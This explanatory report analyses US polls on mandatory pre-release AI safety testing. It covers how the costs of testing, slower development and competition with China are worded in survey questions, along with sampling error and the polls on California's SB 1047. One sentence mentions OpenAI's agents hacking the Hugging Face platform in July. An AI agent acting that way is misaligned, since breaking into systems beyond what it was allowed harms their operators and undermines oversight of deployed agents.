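# How cost, speed and competition with China change public support for mandatory AI safety testing

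## What a testing mandate is and how polls ask about its price

Companies that build advanced AI models, the systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, usually test a new model for dangers before they release it. Testers check, for instance, whether the model would help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. As of early December 2026, no US federal statute requires this. A testing mandate is a legal duty to have an AI model tested for safety before release, by its developer or an outside body.

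In polls, large majorities of Americans favor such a mandate, but most of the questions don't mention its possible drawbacks. Opponents expect it to slow progress, cost money, eliminate jobs and perhaps end the American lead over China. Some pollsters and academic researchers have included those drawbacks in their questions to see how much support remains. How they present the drawbacks greatly affects what their results mean.

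### What the current bills would require

Congress has three serious proposals on frontier AI (the most advanced models), according to *The strongest AI bills yet*, an article in the newsletter Transformer (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Each would place a new regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block a dangerous model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two House Democrats and a House Republican, goes furthest. Government evaluators would work inside the AI companies and test each model before the company used it internally or offered it to customers. The model would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could stop its release. Most of these measures would take 18 months to come into force. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a company to get a license before releasing an advanced model, and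 independent organizations rather than the government would run the tests.

Some proposals are milder. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, reviewed a framework that would require developers to have their models evaluated before release by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal office that tests AI models. CAISI could not block a release, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. The institute worried that such a requirement would be only as effective as CAISI's staff and tools allowed. *A view from DC*, published by the privacy professionals' association IAPP, explains that an earlier bipartisan bill relied on private audits after training, with no pre-release review and no veto for any federal agency.

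Advocates of a mandate care about these differences. In a letter to Senate leaders dated September 16, 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI 2026), Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and other groups asked for mandatory, independent audits. A law that let companies test their own models would be a testing mandate as defined here, but it would not meet the signers' request.

The design also determines how long a mandate could delay a release. If a developer may ship once a deadline passes, the test itself can't delay the release beyond that deadline. A licensing system may have no such limit. Most survey questions don't specify the design, so two respondents who both say they support "safety testing" may have different laws in mind.

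### The three objections, and who makes them

**Testing slows development.** The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for removing federal regulations so that companies could develop and deploy AI faster (Klaus, Baldassare and colleagues, *Carnegie California AI Survey*, 2025). Vice President JD Vance had told a summit in Paris that February that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off." Fear of a chilling effect is also a reason the federal government opposes state rules on frontier AI, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS).

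The main reply comes from the law professor Gilad Abiri, who argues in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) that clear rules often speed up innovation, because they reduce uncertainty and because companies report that well-designed governance streamlines their work. Abiri also acknowledges that much of the research on regulation and innovation concerns environmental rules. That makes it weak evidence about how a pre-release test would affect an AI company's schedule.

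Many Americans would not mind if testing slowed AI development. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) collects five national polls from 2026 in which between 55% and 77% of respondents said that AI was moving too fast or that companies should slow down or stop. To someone who holds that view, slower development is a reason to support testing, so a pollster who presents it as a drawback cannot assume that every respondent will see it as one.

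**Testing raises costs and drives firms away.** President Trump's AI adviser David Sacks complained in an October 2025 post on X that a "frenzy" of state regulation was damaging startups. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* describes companies' objections to provisions of a bill that would require audits and impose civil penalties of $1 million per violation. Abiri cites a 2023 Reuters report that OpenAI might leave the European Union if its rules proved too strict. Opponents of California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill on safety testing for the largest models, similarly predicted that firms would leave the state.

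Senator Ted Cruz of Texas has a narrower complaint. He wants federal rules to prevent what he calls a chaotic patchwork of state laws, as Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports. His complaint is about who should regulate, so a single federal testing mandate could in principle address it. Representative Scott Peters, a California Democrat, made that case for the FRONTIER Act, the third of the current federal proposals. In a statement released by the Office of Rep. Obernolte, he argued for uniform standards in place of fifty different ones. On costs more generally, supporters can point out that many proposals bind only the largest developers, not startups. Abiri adds that investment tends to flow toward regulated markets.

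One argument against mandatory testing is that it helps China. In September 2026, after several AI company leaders had called for a slower pace, Trump told reporters that the United States was leading China and that "whoever wins AI, wins," but he also said "we can put guardrails" (quoted in Hendrix). Others have taken a harder line. In May 2025, Cruz chaired a Senate hearing titled "Winning the AI Race," and supporters of a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws warned that the country would lose to China without it. In a submission to the government that year, OpenAI wrote that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030."

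Abiri argues that technological leads in AI are too short to be worth the sacrifice, since the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months. The same figure can also support the opposing view, because a country with a narrow lead has less time to spare for testing. Another reply is that a country doesn't have to choose between leading in AI and managing its risks. Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, said in the statement from Obernolte's office that America can lead in AI "while being clear-eyed about the risks." Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment has pointed out that Chinese AI companies took off after Beijing regulated AI. That shows regulation and growth can coexist, but not how fast the companies would have grown without the rules.

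In politics, objections about cost, speed and competition with China tend to come up together. The Washington Examiner's *Artificial intelligence agency and safety rules have overwhelming support, poll shows* reports industry warnings that new rules could slow development and put the country at a disadvantage to China. Pollsters often combine the objections in a single question too, so nobody can tell which one changed people's answers.

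### Support when the question mentions no drawback

A plain question asks whether people support a measure without mentioning any cost or drawback, for example, "Do you support or oppose a law requiring companies to test new AI models for safety before releasing them?" The answers provide a baseline for measuring any loss of support when a question does mention a drawback.

For the Carnegie survey, the polling company YouGov questioned 1,601 adults in California between June 27 and July 24, 2025. Of these, 77% agreed that the government should make AI companies run safety tests on their most advanced systems and set out in detail how they would prevent harm; 57% agreed strongly. Because the statement combined a test and a plan, respondents could not show support for only one of them. Klaus and colleagues also did not specify who would run the test or what would happen if a model failed.

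A Massachusetts poll published in July 2026 found similar support for a related policy. MassINC Polling Group's *Anthropic AI Survey* (2026) covered 1,264 registered voters and was sponsored by Anthropic, the maker of Claude. GBH, the Boston public broadcaster, noted in its coverage that Anthropic has long supported stronger oversight than many of its competitors. The main question described a proposal that would require the largest AI companies to assess catastrophic risks, publish safety plans and report serious incidents to the state's attorney general, with penalties for failing to comply. The proposal would not require companies to test models before release. Among respondents, 75% supported it, 13% opposed it, and 12% did not know or declined to answer.

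The same poll has another item closer to testing, on making companies "regularly check" whether their systems could cause very serious harm, such as biological incidents or cyberattacks. It drew 85% support and 9% opposition. Even this item doesn't tie the checks to release, so they carry no obvious delay.

Only 13% of respondents had heard a great deal or a fair amount about efforts by Massachusetts lawmakers to write safety rules for powerful AI, and 34% had heard nothing. People who first learn of a proposal in a survey may well answer differently once they hear objections to it, which is why polls ask about it in other ways.

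### Other ways to ask

A trade-off question makes people choose between safety and something else, such as speed or a lead over China. An example is "Should the government require safety tests for AI even if that means slower development, or allow faster development even if that means fewer tests?" Gallup asked Americans a question of this type in 2025. Unlike a plain question, this format makes respondents rank two good things. But it also presupposes that the two conflict, so a respondent who agrees with Houchin that the country can have both must either accept that premise or answer "not sure."

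An argument question presents the case for and against a measure before asking respondents whether they support it. *AI Toplines* (2026), from the AI Policy Institute, an organization that studies and polls on AI policy, contains a series of these questions. One is about a formal safety review of advanced models before release. Respondents read that supporters say powerful AI should undergo checks like other products that affect public safety, while opponents say a review "could create red tape, slow innovation," and give officials too much control over which products reach the public. Respondents then say whether they support or oppose the review.

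A poll question that gives arguments from both sides is closer to a real political debate, where voters hear both. The results are harder to interpret, though, because the pollster adds two arguments to the plain question at once. If support doesn't change, perhaps neither argument had any effect, or perhaps both did and they cancelled out. Support also depends on how strongly the pollster words each argument.

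A split-sample poll randomly assigns respondents to different wordings of a question. One half might read, "Would you support or oppose a law requiring safety tests before an AI model is released?" The other half would read the same sentence with the added clause "even if the tests delayed new models by six months." The loss of support is the first half's support minus the second half's, in percentage points. When a question includes arguments for and against a policy, a researcher can use four random groups to measure the effect of each argument separately. One group reads no argument, one reads only the case for, one reads only the case against, and one reads both.

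A conjoint experiment varies many features together. Respondents see two made-up policies side by side and pick one, usually several times over:

| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Who tests the model | A government office | The developer |
| Delay before release | Six months | None |
| Effect on prices | None | AI services cost 10% more |
| Rules in China | Similar rules | No such rules |

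A computer fills in the cells at random for each respondent. Over thousands of choices, every feature appears equally often alongside every other, so the researcher can compare how often people pick policies with and without a given feature. If people choose policies with a six-month delay 46% of the time and policies without any delay 54% of the time, the delay lowers a policy's chance of being chosen by 8 percentage points on average. This figure compares policies with each other and does not measure the share of the public that supports a mandate. Respondents have to choose one policy even if they dislike both, so the average policy wins exactly half the time.

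### Why random assignment matters

Suppose one pollster asks a plain question in June and finds 75% support, and another asks a trade-off question in September and finds 60%. The 15-point difference is not necessarily the effect of the drawback, because the two groups of respondents may differ in age or politics, and events over the summer may have changed opinions. The answer options also differ. Opponents of the mandate reject a law in the first poll and choose faster development in the second, and these are different choices.

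Two polls from September 2026, both in Hendrix's collection, show how large such gaps can become. Quinnipiac University found that 77% of adults wanted AI companies to stop or slow down, while CBS News and YouGov had found 55% about a week earlier. Quinnipiac asked about stopping or slowing the development of "powerful AI systems" until their safety can be evaluated, and the CBS question included no such condition. That may well explain part of the 22-point difference, but how much is unknown because the pollsters also used different samples and descriptions of what would slow down.

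Asking both questions in a single poll removes some of these problems but not the main one. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a report on its June poll of 1,007 likely voters, lists eight questions about federal oversight, with support between 59% and 78%, and concludes that support persists across framings. That is a fair description, since a majority supported oversight in every question, but the range doesn't show the effect of any particular phrase. Support was 59% for government safety testing and 65% for a formal safety review, and both questions mentioned slower innovation or development. But the first described existing cooperation between the government and AI companies on national security risks, while the second described a possible executive order. The arguments attributed to supporters and critics also differed. Any of these differences could have produced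 the 6-point gap.

The order of questions also affects the answers. People who answer several questions on one subject still have the earlier arguments in mind when they reach the later questions, and some try to keep their answers consistent.

Random assignment deals with all these problems. If chance alone decides who reads which version of a question, the two halves of the sample will be alike, apart from luck, in their politics and everything else, including things the pollster never thought to measure. Both halves also answer in the same week and at the same point in the survey, so the only systematic difference between them is the wording. This works even in an opt-in panel, a pool of people who signed up to take online surveys, like the one the AI Policy Institute used. Such a panel may misstate the level of support in the country, but the comparison between its halves is still fair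 for the people in it. The rest of the public might react more or less strongly to the change in wording.

The two versions must differ in only one respect. If the pollster adds a delay and also changes "safety tests" to "government safety tests," random assignment will let them measure the combined effect of the two changes, but not the effect of either alone.

### How to read a difference between two halves

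Luck still has to be accounted for. Take 1,000 people, split at random into two halves of 500. In the half that reads no drawback, 75% support a testing mandate. In the half that reads one, 68% do. The loss of support is 7 points. Its 95% interval, the usual allowance for chance, is the loss plus or minus

1.96 × √[ p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ ]

where p₁ and p₂ are the two shares in favor and n₁ and n₂ the sizes of the halves. With the numbers filled in:

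1.96 × √[ (0.75 × 0.25)/500 + (0.68 × 0.32)/500 ] ≈ 0.056

The margin of error on the 7-point loss is 5.6 points either way, so the interval runs from about 1.4 to 12.6 points. The drawback probably reduced support, but the effect could about as easily be trivial as substantial. To narrow the interval to 3 points either way, the pollster would need roughly 1,730 people in each half. For a group that makes up a third of the original sample, such as the supporters of one party, the interval widens to almost 10 points either way, and a 7-point loss could easily be noise.

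The formula also slightly understates the uncertainty in most real polls, because it assumes simple random samples. Pollsters weight their respondents to match the population, and weighting adds uncertainty. The AI Policy Institute gives a margin of error of 4.2 points for its 1,007 voters, while a simple random sample of that size would have a margin of 3.1. If the interval in the example grew in the same proportion, it would extend about 7.6 points either way and include zero.

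A loss of support also has to go somewhere. Since the shares for "support," "oppose" and "not sure" add up to 100%, every point that leaves the first must turn up in one of the others. Net support, the percentage in favor minus the percentage against, shows why the destination matters:

| Version of the question | Support | Oppose | Not sure | Net support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No drawback | 75% | 15% | 10% | +60 |
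| Drawback; the loss goes to "oppose" | 68% | 22% | 10% | +46 |
| Drawback; the loss goes to "not sure" | 68% | 15% | 17% | +53 |

Support falls by 7 points whether people move to "oppose" or to "not sure", but net support falls by 14 points in the first case and 7 in the second. People who move to "oppose" have accepted the objection, at least while they fill in the survey. Those who move to "not sure" may only want to know more, and a good reply from supporters might bring them back. Reporting only the share in favor hides this distinction. Leaving out the "not sure" option hides it too, because hesitant people are then pushed to one side or the other.

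The totals also don't show how many people the drawback would sway. A loss of 7 points could mean that 7 in every 100 people would drop their support after reading about the drawback, or that 12 would drop it while 5 others, perhaps glad to hear that AI would slow down, would start supporting the mandate. Each respondent read only one version, so the experiment can't distinguish these cases.

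## Safety rules against slower development

In April and May 2025, Gallup asked American adults to choose between AI safety rules and faster development. Vigers and Lall, in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, report that 80% wanted the government to "maintain rules for AI safety and data security," even if that meant "developing AI capabilities more slowly." Another 9% wanted it to give priority to "developing AI capabilities as quickly as possible," even if that meant "reducing rules for AI safety and data security," and 11% were unsure. Gallup and a nonprofit, the Special Competitive Studies Project, surveyed 3,128 adults online, according to Uchida (2025), in *Key takeaways on Americans’ use and knowledge of and trust in AI*.

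This lopsided result doesn't show that 80% of Americans support mandatory testing. Neither option mentions testing, and Vigers and Lall note that the poll did not explore which rules people wanted to keep. Someone who worries about leaks of personal data but has no opinion on tests for dangerous models could easily have chosen the rules. When Gallup asked about testing elsewhere in the survey, 72% said independent experts should test AI systems for safety before release, 48% said the government should and 37% said each company should (people could evidently pick more than one). That question didn't mention slower development, so the answers don't show how many of the 72% would accept a delay.

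Gallup's 80% combines people who want stricter rules with people who want no change, because the safety option was to "maintain" rules and the speed option involved cutting them. No federal law required pre-release tests in 2025, so a respondent could want to keep the existing rules and still oppose a testing mandate.

Gallup surveyed another 3,152 adults in June 2026. Its summary, *SCSP American Priorities for AI* (2026), covers AI use, trust, training and the economy, but gives no new figure for the choice between safety rules and faster development. It therefore doesn't show whether opinion on that choice has changed since 2025. Trust in AI stayed low, and people became less optimistic about its effect on the economy, productivity and jobs. These findings give little reason to think that support for faster development has grown, but they are only indirect evidence.

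YouGov has repeated a question about AI regulation that doesn't mention speed. In YouGov's *AI Uses poll results*, from April 2025, 38% of respondents wanted AI to be "much more regulated" and 35% "somewhat more." A year later, YouGov (2026) found 48% and 27%. Total support for more regulation barely changed, from 73% to 75%, but many people seem to have moved from mild to strong support.

### Three other polls on rules and speed

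In May 2025, the Harris poll for the news site Axios asked 2,123 adults to choose between two approaches to AI development. The first, quoted in AURN News' *Most Americans Say AI Is Advancing Too Quickly*, was that businesses should "take AI creation slowly and get it right the first time," even if breakthroughs came later. The second was to develop AI quickly and accept mistakes along the way. Axios' *Americans to business* (2025) reports that 77% chose the slower approach and 23% the faster one, with majorities of every generation choosing the slower.

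That wording favors caution, because getting something right the first time is attractive in almost any field. The question also doesn't mention legal requirements, and a respondent may want companies to take their time but still object to the government forcing them to.

The polling firm Change Research did ask about government. In its March 2025 survey of US voters, 62% wanted "strict rules to make AI safe and fair, even if it slows innovation," while 20% preferred fewer rules to promote innovation and competitiveness, even at a higher risk, according to Change Research's *How Voters View AI Safety and Innovation*. The other 18% chose neither. Here the safety option is more demanding than Gallup's, because "strict" rules go beyond whatever rules exist. It also adds fairness, which a safety test may not address at all. (A later survey by the firm, which Change Research's *Voters Prioritize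 AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* describes, made China the price.)

The least favorable result for the safety side comes from a poll that the advocacy group Demand Progress published in October 2025. The poll, Bullfinch Group's *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults* (2025), questioned 2,000 adults online between September 6 and 11. Asked which was more important, 54% chose "to have more government oversight, even if it means slower AI progress," 23% chose "to have faster AI progress, even if it means less government oversight," and 23% were unsure.

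| Poll | What the safety side offers | What the speed side offers | Safety | Speed | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, in Vigers and Lall | Maintain rules | Fastest development, fewer rules | 80% | 9% | 11% |
| Harris, in Axios | Companies go slowly and get it right | Companies go fast and make mistakes | 77% | 23% | None reported |
| Change Research | Strict government rules | Innovation, fewer rules | 62% | 20% | 18% |
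| Bullfinch Group | More government oversight | Faster progress, less oversight | 54% | 23% | 23% |

### Why the safety share runs from 54% to 80%

Some of the spread comes from people who took neither side. Without them, the safety share is 90% in the Gallup poll, 77% in the Harris poll, 76% in the Change Research poll and 70% in the Bullfinch poll. The range shrinks from 26 points to 20, and the polls other than Gallup's are within 7 points of one another. This calculation assumes that undecided people would split like everyone else if pressed, which may be wrong. Still, it suggests that the Harris figure is high partly because the poll had no "unsure" answer, and that Gallup's is high for some other reason.

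The word "maintain" in Gallup's question is the most likely reason its 80% support was so far above Bullfinch's 54%. Bullfinch offered more oversight or less, so people satisfied with the current amount had to pick a direction or say "unsure." In Gallup's poll, they could choose the rules. Questions that ask for "more" without mentioning speed also get less than 80% support, such as YouGov's in April 2025 (73%). Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 66% wanted more regulation in October 2026, up six points from December 2025. The December figure was therefore about 60%, only 6 points above what Bullfinch had found three months earlier with slower progress in the question. Different pollsters' samples aren't strictly comparable, but most of the gap between Gallup and Bullfinch could exist even if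 nobody minded a slowdown.

People who support AI safety rules disagree about who should write them. Almost all of Gallup's respondents (97%) agreed that AI safety and security should be subject to rules, but only 54% said the US government should create the rules for private companies. About as many (53%) wanted companies to draw up a shared set of rules. A respondent who wants strict standards from an independent body has good reason to choose safety rules in Gallup's poll but hesitate over "more government oversight" in Bullfinch's.

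A June 2026 poll also suggests that speed is not the main cause. The AI Policy Institute asked likely voters to choose between required and voluntary government review of advanced models, with no mention of pace, and 65% chose required review. Slightly more, 69%, chose a greater focus on safety review when the alternative was to avoid new review requirements and help American companies "develop AI quickly." The second question also listed cyberattacks, bioweapons and nuclear attacks among the risks that a review would look for, which may have more than offset any support lost over speed.

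The pollsters also described the trade-off differently. Gallup asked about slower development of AI "capabilities," a dry word for something that people frightened of powerful AI may not want. Change Research and Bullfinch asked about risks to "innovation" and "progress," which most people like. None of the four polls varied this word alone, so we can only guess at its effect.

### The missing 22 points in the Demand Progress poll

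The Bullfinch survey looks at first like a direct measurement of what speed costs. The same 2,000 people also answered a plain question about whether AI companies should have to "prove their systems are safe before releasing them to the public." That is close to a testing mandate, and arguably stricter, because a company can run a test without proving anything. Of all adults, 76% said yes. Support for the safety side was 22 points lower on the question about oversight and speed:

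| | Proof of safety before release | Oversight against speed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety side | 76% | 54% | −22 |
| Other side | 12% | 23% | +11 |
| Unsure | 12% | 23% | +11 |
| Net support | +64 | +31 | −33 |

Half of the 22-point drop went to the other side and half to "unsure". Among the 1,700 registered voters in the sample of 2,000, the drop was the same, from 79% to 57%, but more than half of it went to the other side. In this group, 10% were against proof of safety and 24% were for faster progress, while the "unsure" share rose from 10% to 19%.

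The 22-point gap does not measure how much support a proof-of-safety law would lose by slowing progress, because the second question replaced the proof requirement with "more government oversight." That phrase could mean anything from a new inspectorate to a ban on certain uses. Someone can consistently want companies to prove their products safe and still choose faster progress over more government oversight. They may want an independent laboratory to check the proof. Gallup found a gap of similar size when speed was not at issue, with 72% wanting independent experts to test AI systems and 48% wanting the government to do it.

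The format changed too, and choosing faster AI progress is more appealing than rejecting a requirement.

Bullfinch's other two AI questions, neither of which mentioned speed, drew almost as many unsure answers. One asked whether people harmed by faulty AI recommendations should be able to hold developers liable or whether Congress should shield the companies, and 21% were unsure. The other asked whether AI could be used in dangerous ways in the next few years, and 20% were unsure. Of the four questions, only the one on proof of safety left unusually few people undecided. The rise in unsure answers from 12% to 23% may therefore show only that a simple demand is easier to answer than a choice between two abstract statements.

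The totals also don't show how many people said yes to proof of safety without choosing more oversight. At least 22% of adults must have done so, and the figure could be as high as 46% if everyone who didn't choose oversight said yes to proof. Because the same people answered both questions, Bullfinch could narrow this range by cross-tabulating the answers. That would show who changed sides, but not how many did so because of speed. To measure that, a pollster would need a split sample, with "even if it means slower AI progress" added to the proof-of-safety question for one half.

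### Support for rules without a rival option

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) used similar wording in September 2026. It found that 86% of adults supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards, "even if it slows down AI development," and 9% opposed it. Support was higher than in any of the four polls above. Respondents only had to say whether they supported the standards, not choose between the standards and faster development. The standards were also "independent," which avoids the problem with government oversight. In the same poll, 81% said safety should come before innovation, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026).

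A question without the slowdown clause, polled two months earlier, gives a rough idea of how much the clause reduced support. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) reports that 89% of 1,690 adults backed independent review of the most powerful AI systems before deployment. The 3-point gap between the polls is within their combined margin of error of about 4.5 points. The comparison is imperfect because a review is different from a standard that a company has to meet. Also, OpenAI's agents hacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July, and if that incident had raised support for safety rules by late September, it would have hidden some of the loss from the slowdown clause. The two polls are compatible with no loss or a modest one, but a 20-point loss would be hard to reconcile with them unless opinion changed a great deal over the summer.

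The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, published a survey that asked about deliberately slower AI development. Between September 29 and October 5, 2025, the firm Bryson Gillette asked 2,000 American adults how strongly they supported or opposed several approaches to developing advanced AI. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports that nearly three-quarters supported slow, heavily regulated development and just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until safety is proven.

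Respondents judged each approach separately, so they never had to give one up to get another. Among people who work in AI, 52% supported unrestricted development and more supported heavily regulated development, so at least a few must have supported both, even though the two contradict each other. The three-quarters figure shows that the word "slow" doesn't put most people off, but not whether they would rank slow development above fast.

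Outside the United States, the evidence on this trade-off is thinner. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research program, surveyed 6,961 people in Brazil, Denmark, Japan, the Netherlands, South Africa and the United States in April 2025. AlgoSoc's *Governments want to ease AI regulation for innovation, but do citizens agree?* (2025) reports that people in all six countries rejected the idea that technology companies should be free to develop AI without government restrictions, and wanted governments to decide when AI is safe. They also wanted regulation to cover only high-risk systems, and many were ambivalent about how to regulate. The researchers did not ask whether people would accept less innovation in return for more regulation. They asked which three aspects of life AI regulation should protect. Human rights came first in every country, and technological innovation did fairly well in Japan, South Africa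 and the United States. These answers show people's priorities, but people may believe that regulation can serve all of them.

### Whether "slower" still counts as a cost

In the five 2026 polls that Hendrix collected, most Americans thought AI was moving too fast or wanted it to slow down, so many may not see slower development as a drawback. The table gives the full answers, along with those in Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026).

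| Poll, 2026 | Too fast, or slow down or stop | About right, or keep the current pace | Too slow, or speed up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News, January | 59% | 33% | 6% |
| Pew, February | 63% | 19% | 2% |
| CBS News/YouGov, September | 55% | 37% | 7% |
| Quinnipiac, September | 77% | 14% | 5% |
| AP-NORC, September | 64% | 27% | 8% |
| Economist/YouGov, October | 71% | 21% | 1% |

No more than 8% wanted AI to move faster, whatever the question's wording. Slower development would be unwelcome to between 19% and 44% of the public, counting both this group and those who were happy with the current pace. Adding "even if it slows down AI development" to a plain question could even increase support.

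Quinnipiac's figures allow a rough estimate of how many people who don't want a slowdown still accept safety rules. In that poll, 19% wanted AI companies to keep the current pace or go faster, but only 9% opposed safety standards that might slow development. Even if every opponent came from the 19%, about half of that group did not object to the standards. Some of them may have had no opinion, and others may have doubted that the standards would slow development. But for at least part of the public, support for safety rules doesn't depend on a wish to slow AI.

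Some adults who think AI is developing too fast also value innovation. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about half of adults in the AP-NORC poll called it extremely or very important for the government to promote technological innovation. About 8 in 10 said the same of keeping AI under human control. In the poll, 64% said AI was developing too fast. Even if all of the other 36% rated innovation highly, at least about 14% of adults must have thought AI was moving too fast and still rated innovation highly.

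Support for slower development probably depends on what people think it would delay. In Bryson Gillette's survey, 83% called curing diseases a good reason to develop AI that matches human experts, and 70% said the same of faster economic growth. None of the speed questions above told respondents that safety rules might delay a medical treatment. The closest was the Harris poll, where going slowly meant delayed breakthroughs. In that poll, 77% still chose to go slowly, but the faster option involved mistakes.

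## Costs and lost jobs: one California bill under several wordings

Most of the questions about speed concerned AI rules in general. The most useful evidence on costs and jobs comes from a single bill, California's SB 1047, which was the subject of at least eight polls in 2024. Some pollsters told voters only about the dangers the bill addressed, some gave both sides, and one mentioned only costs. Support on the main questions ranged from 28% to 78%.

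### What SB 1047 required

State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced the bill in February 2024. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered AI models that took more than $100 million worth of computing power to train. It also covered models made by modifying one of these with more than $10 million worth of computing power.

SB 1047 required developers to test such a model themselves before releasing it, to assess whether it could cause or help cause a "critical harm," such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They had to keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests, take reasonable care to add safeguards, and hold the model back if an unreasonable risk remained. From 2026, an outside auditor would check compliance every year.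 If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could seek a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, or up to 30% for a later violation.

Both houses passed the bill in late August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill might curtail innovation and that it applied only to the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public "a false sense of security." He didn't mention any opinion polls. KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes* reports that a year later he signed SB 53, a transparency bill from the same senator.

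### Wordings that mention only the danger

The lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that co-sponsored the bill, commissioned the earliest of these polls, according to the magazine The American Prospect. David Binder Research's *California Likely Voter Survey* (2024) polled 800 likely voters from May 18 to 22. They heard that the proposal would require companies developing the most powerful AI systems "to test for safety risks before releasing them." If a test showed that a system could cause a catastrophe, for instance by shutting down the power grid or creating biological weapons, the company would have to add reasonable safeguards. The attorney general could take action against a company that did not meet these requirements.

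Support was 77%, and it rose to 82% after respondents learned more about the bill's main provisions. The firm did not publish the share opposed, but it can't have been more than 23% on the first question, so net support was at least +54.

In September, YouGov put almost the same description to 1,136 registered voters nationwide for Economic Security Project Action, another co-sponsor. The group's *Registered Voter Omnibus* (2024) reports 78% in favor, 12% against and 10% unsure, or net support of +66.

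The group's press release, Economic Security Project Action's *New YouGov National Poll Shows 80% Support for SB 1047* (2024), used a different figure. The 80% comes from a follow-up question on whether Newsom should sign the bill or reject it, which had no "not sure" option. The other 20% said he should reject it, so the more impressive headline goes with a lower net support of +60. If nobody who had already taken a side switched, most of the undecided chose rejection. (The release also cites a Latino Community Foundation poll in which 75% of California's Latino voters supported the bill.)

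Both descriptions favor the bill partly by omitting requirements that would cost money, namely annual audits, a built-in way to shut a model down, and checks that cloud-computing companies would have to run on some customers. YouGov's version was also slightly out of date, because an August amendment had limited the attorney general's power to sue companies before any harm was imminent. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California’s AI safety bill* (2024) calls this amendment the most significant change to the bill.

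Still, Californians polled in May and Americans polled in September gave almost the same answer to almost the same description of the bill, despite a summer of public argument about it. That makes it less likely that the much lower figures in other polls were due to their dates alone.

### Wordings that give both sides

The AI Policy Institute (AIPI), which favors regulation, asked about SB 1047 in four polls. The first surveyed 1,000 Californians from online panels on July 9. The Future of Life Institute's *SB 1047 Survey* (2024) gives its wording and results. Respondents read that the bill would require safety tests and make developers liable for catastrophic harm if they had not taken appropriate precautions. They also read that supporters worried about cyberattacks and biological weapons, while opponents said the bill would harm innovation, create red tape and "push companies outside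 of California." Opponents also said that the bill would most hurt small developers and open-source developers, who let anyone download and modify their models.

After reading both cases, 59% supported the bill, 20% opposed it and 22% were unsure, for net support of +39. This is the only one of AIPI's published main questions that mentions companies leaving. The wording leaves out how many might leave and what would happen to their workers. The opponents' case also includes an accusation that supporters are "fear mongering," which may have put off some respondents.

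AIPI polled another 1,000 California voters on August 4 and 5. Its release, *Californians Support Strong Version of SB1047, Disagree With Anthropic’s Proposed Changes*, reports 65% support and 25% opposition, or net +40. The release does not give the wording of the main question, but the poll presented arguments from both sides. Support was six points higher than in July and opposition was five points higher, so net support barely changed. Among people who took a side, support was 75% in July and 72% in August. In a separate question, 23% agreed that the bill should be less strict because it might chill innovation, while 55% wanted to leave it as it was.

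A third AIPI poll, in late August, found 70% support, according to The American Prospect. By then, critics were complaining about the institute's questions, so its director, Daniel Colson, wrote the next set with Dean Ball, a research fellow at George Mason University's Mercatus Center who was skeptical of regulating AI. AIPI's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll* reports the responses of 1,018 likely California voters on September 13 and 14. They read that the bill would require safety protocols and audits and create a new state board, and they read both sides' arguments. The bill had 62% support and 25% opposition, a margin of 37 points.

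Ball's involvement makes it hard to blame this result on a rigged question. However, in the joint wording, opponents argued only that the bill would harm open-source AI and concentrate power in the industry. The wording left out compliance costs, lost jobs and companies leaving, so the +37 does not show how people respond to those objections.

Another question in the joint poll produced a narrower margin, with 48% siding with the bill's supporters and 33% with its critics. In the question, critics warned that burdensome rules would stifle innovation and could fall disproportionately on startups and smaller companies. Supporters replied that safety tests would protect the public while keeping California at the forefront of AI. The startup argument may have reduced support for the bill, but the question also named supporters, including Elon Musk, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and the Los Angeles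 Times, and critics, including Nancy Pelosi and the mayor of San Francisco. Those names may have influenced some respondents more than the arguments did.

### A partial comparison within the July poll

AIPI did not split its July sample, so no group read about the bill without the opponents' case. The nearest substitute is a set of questions later in the same poll, which asked about individual provisions without giving arguments:

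| July question | Support | Oppose | Not sure | Net support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The bill, with both sides' arguments | 59% | 20% | 22% | +39 |
| Testing large models for catastrophic capabilities | 67% | 11% | 22% | +56 |
| Liability for catastrophic harm | 70% | 9% | 20% | +61 |
| Cybersecurity, testing, safety protocols and risk management | 73% | 9% | 18% | +64 |
| A new state division to oversee compliance | 53% | 13% | 34% | +40 |

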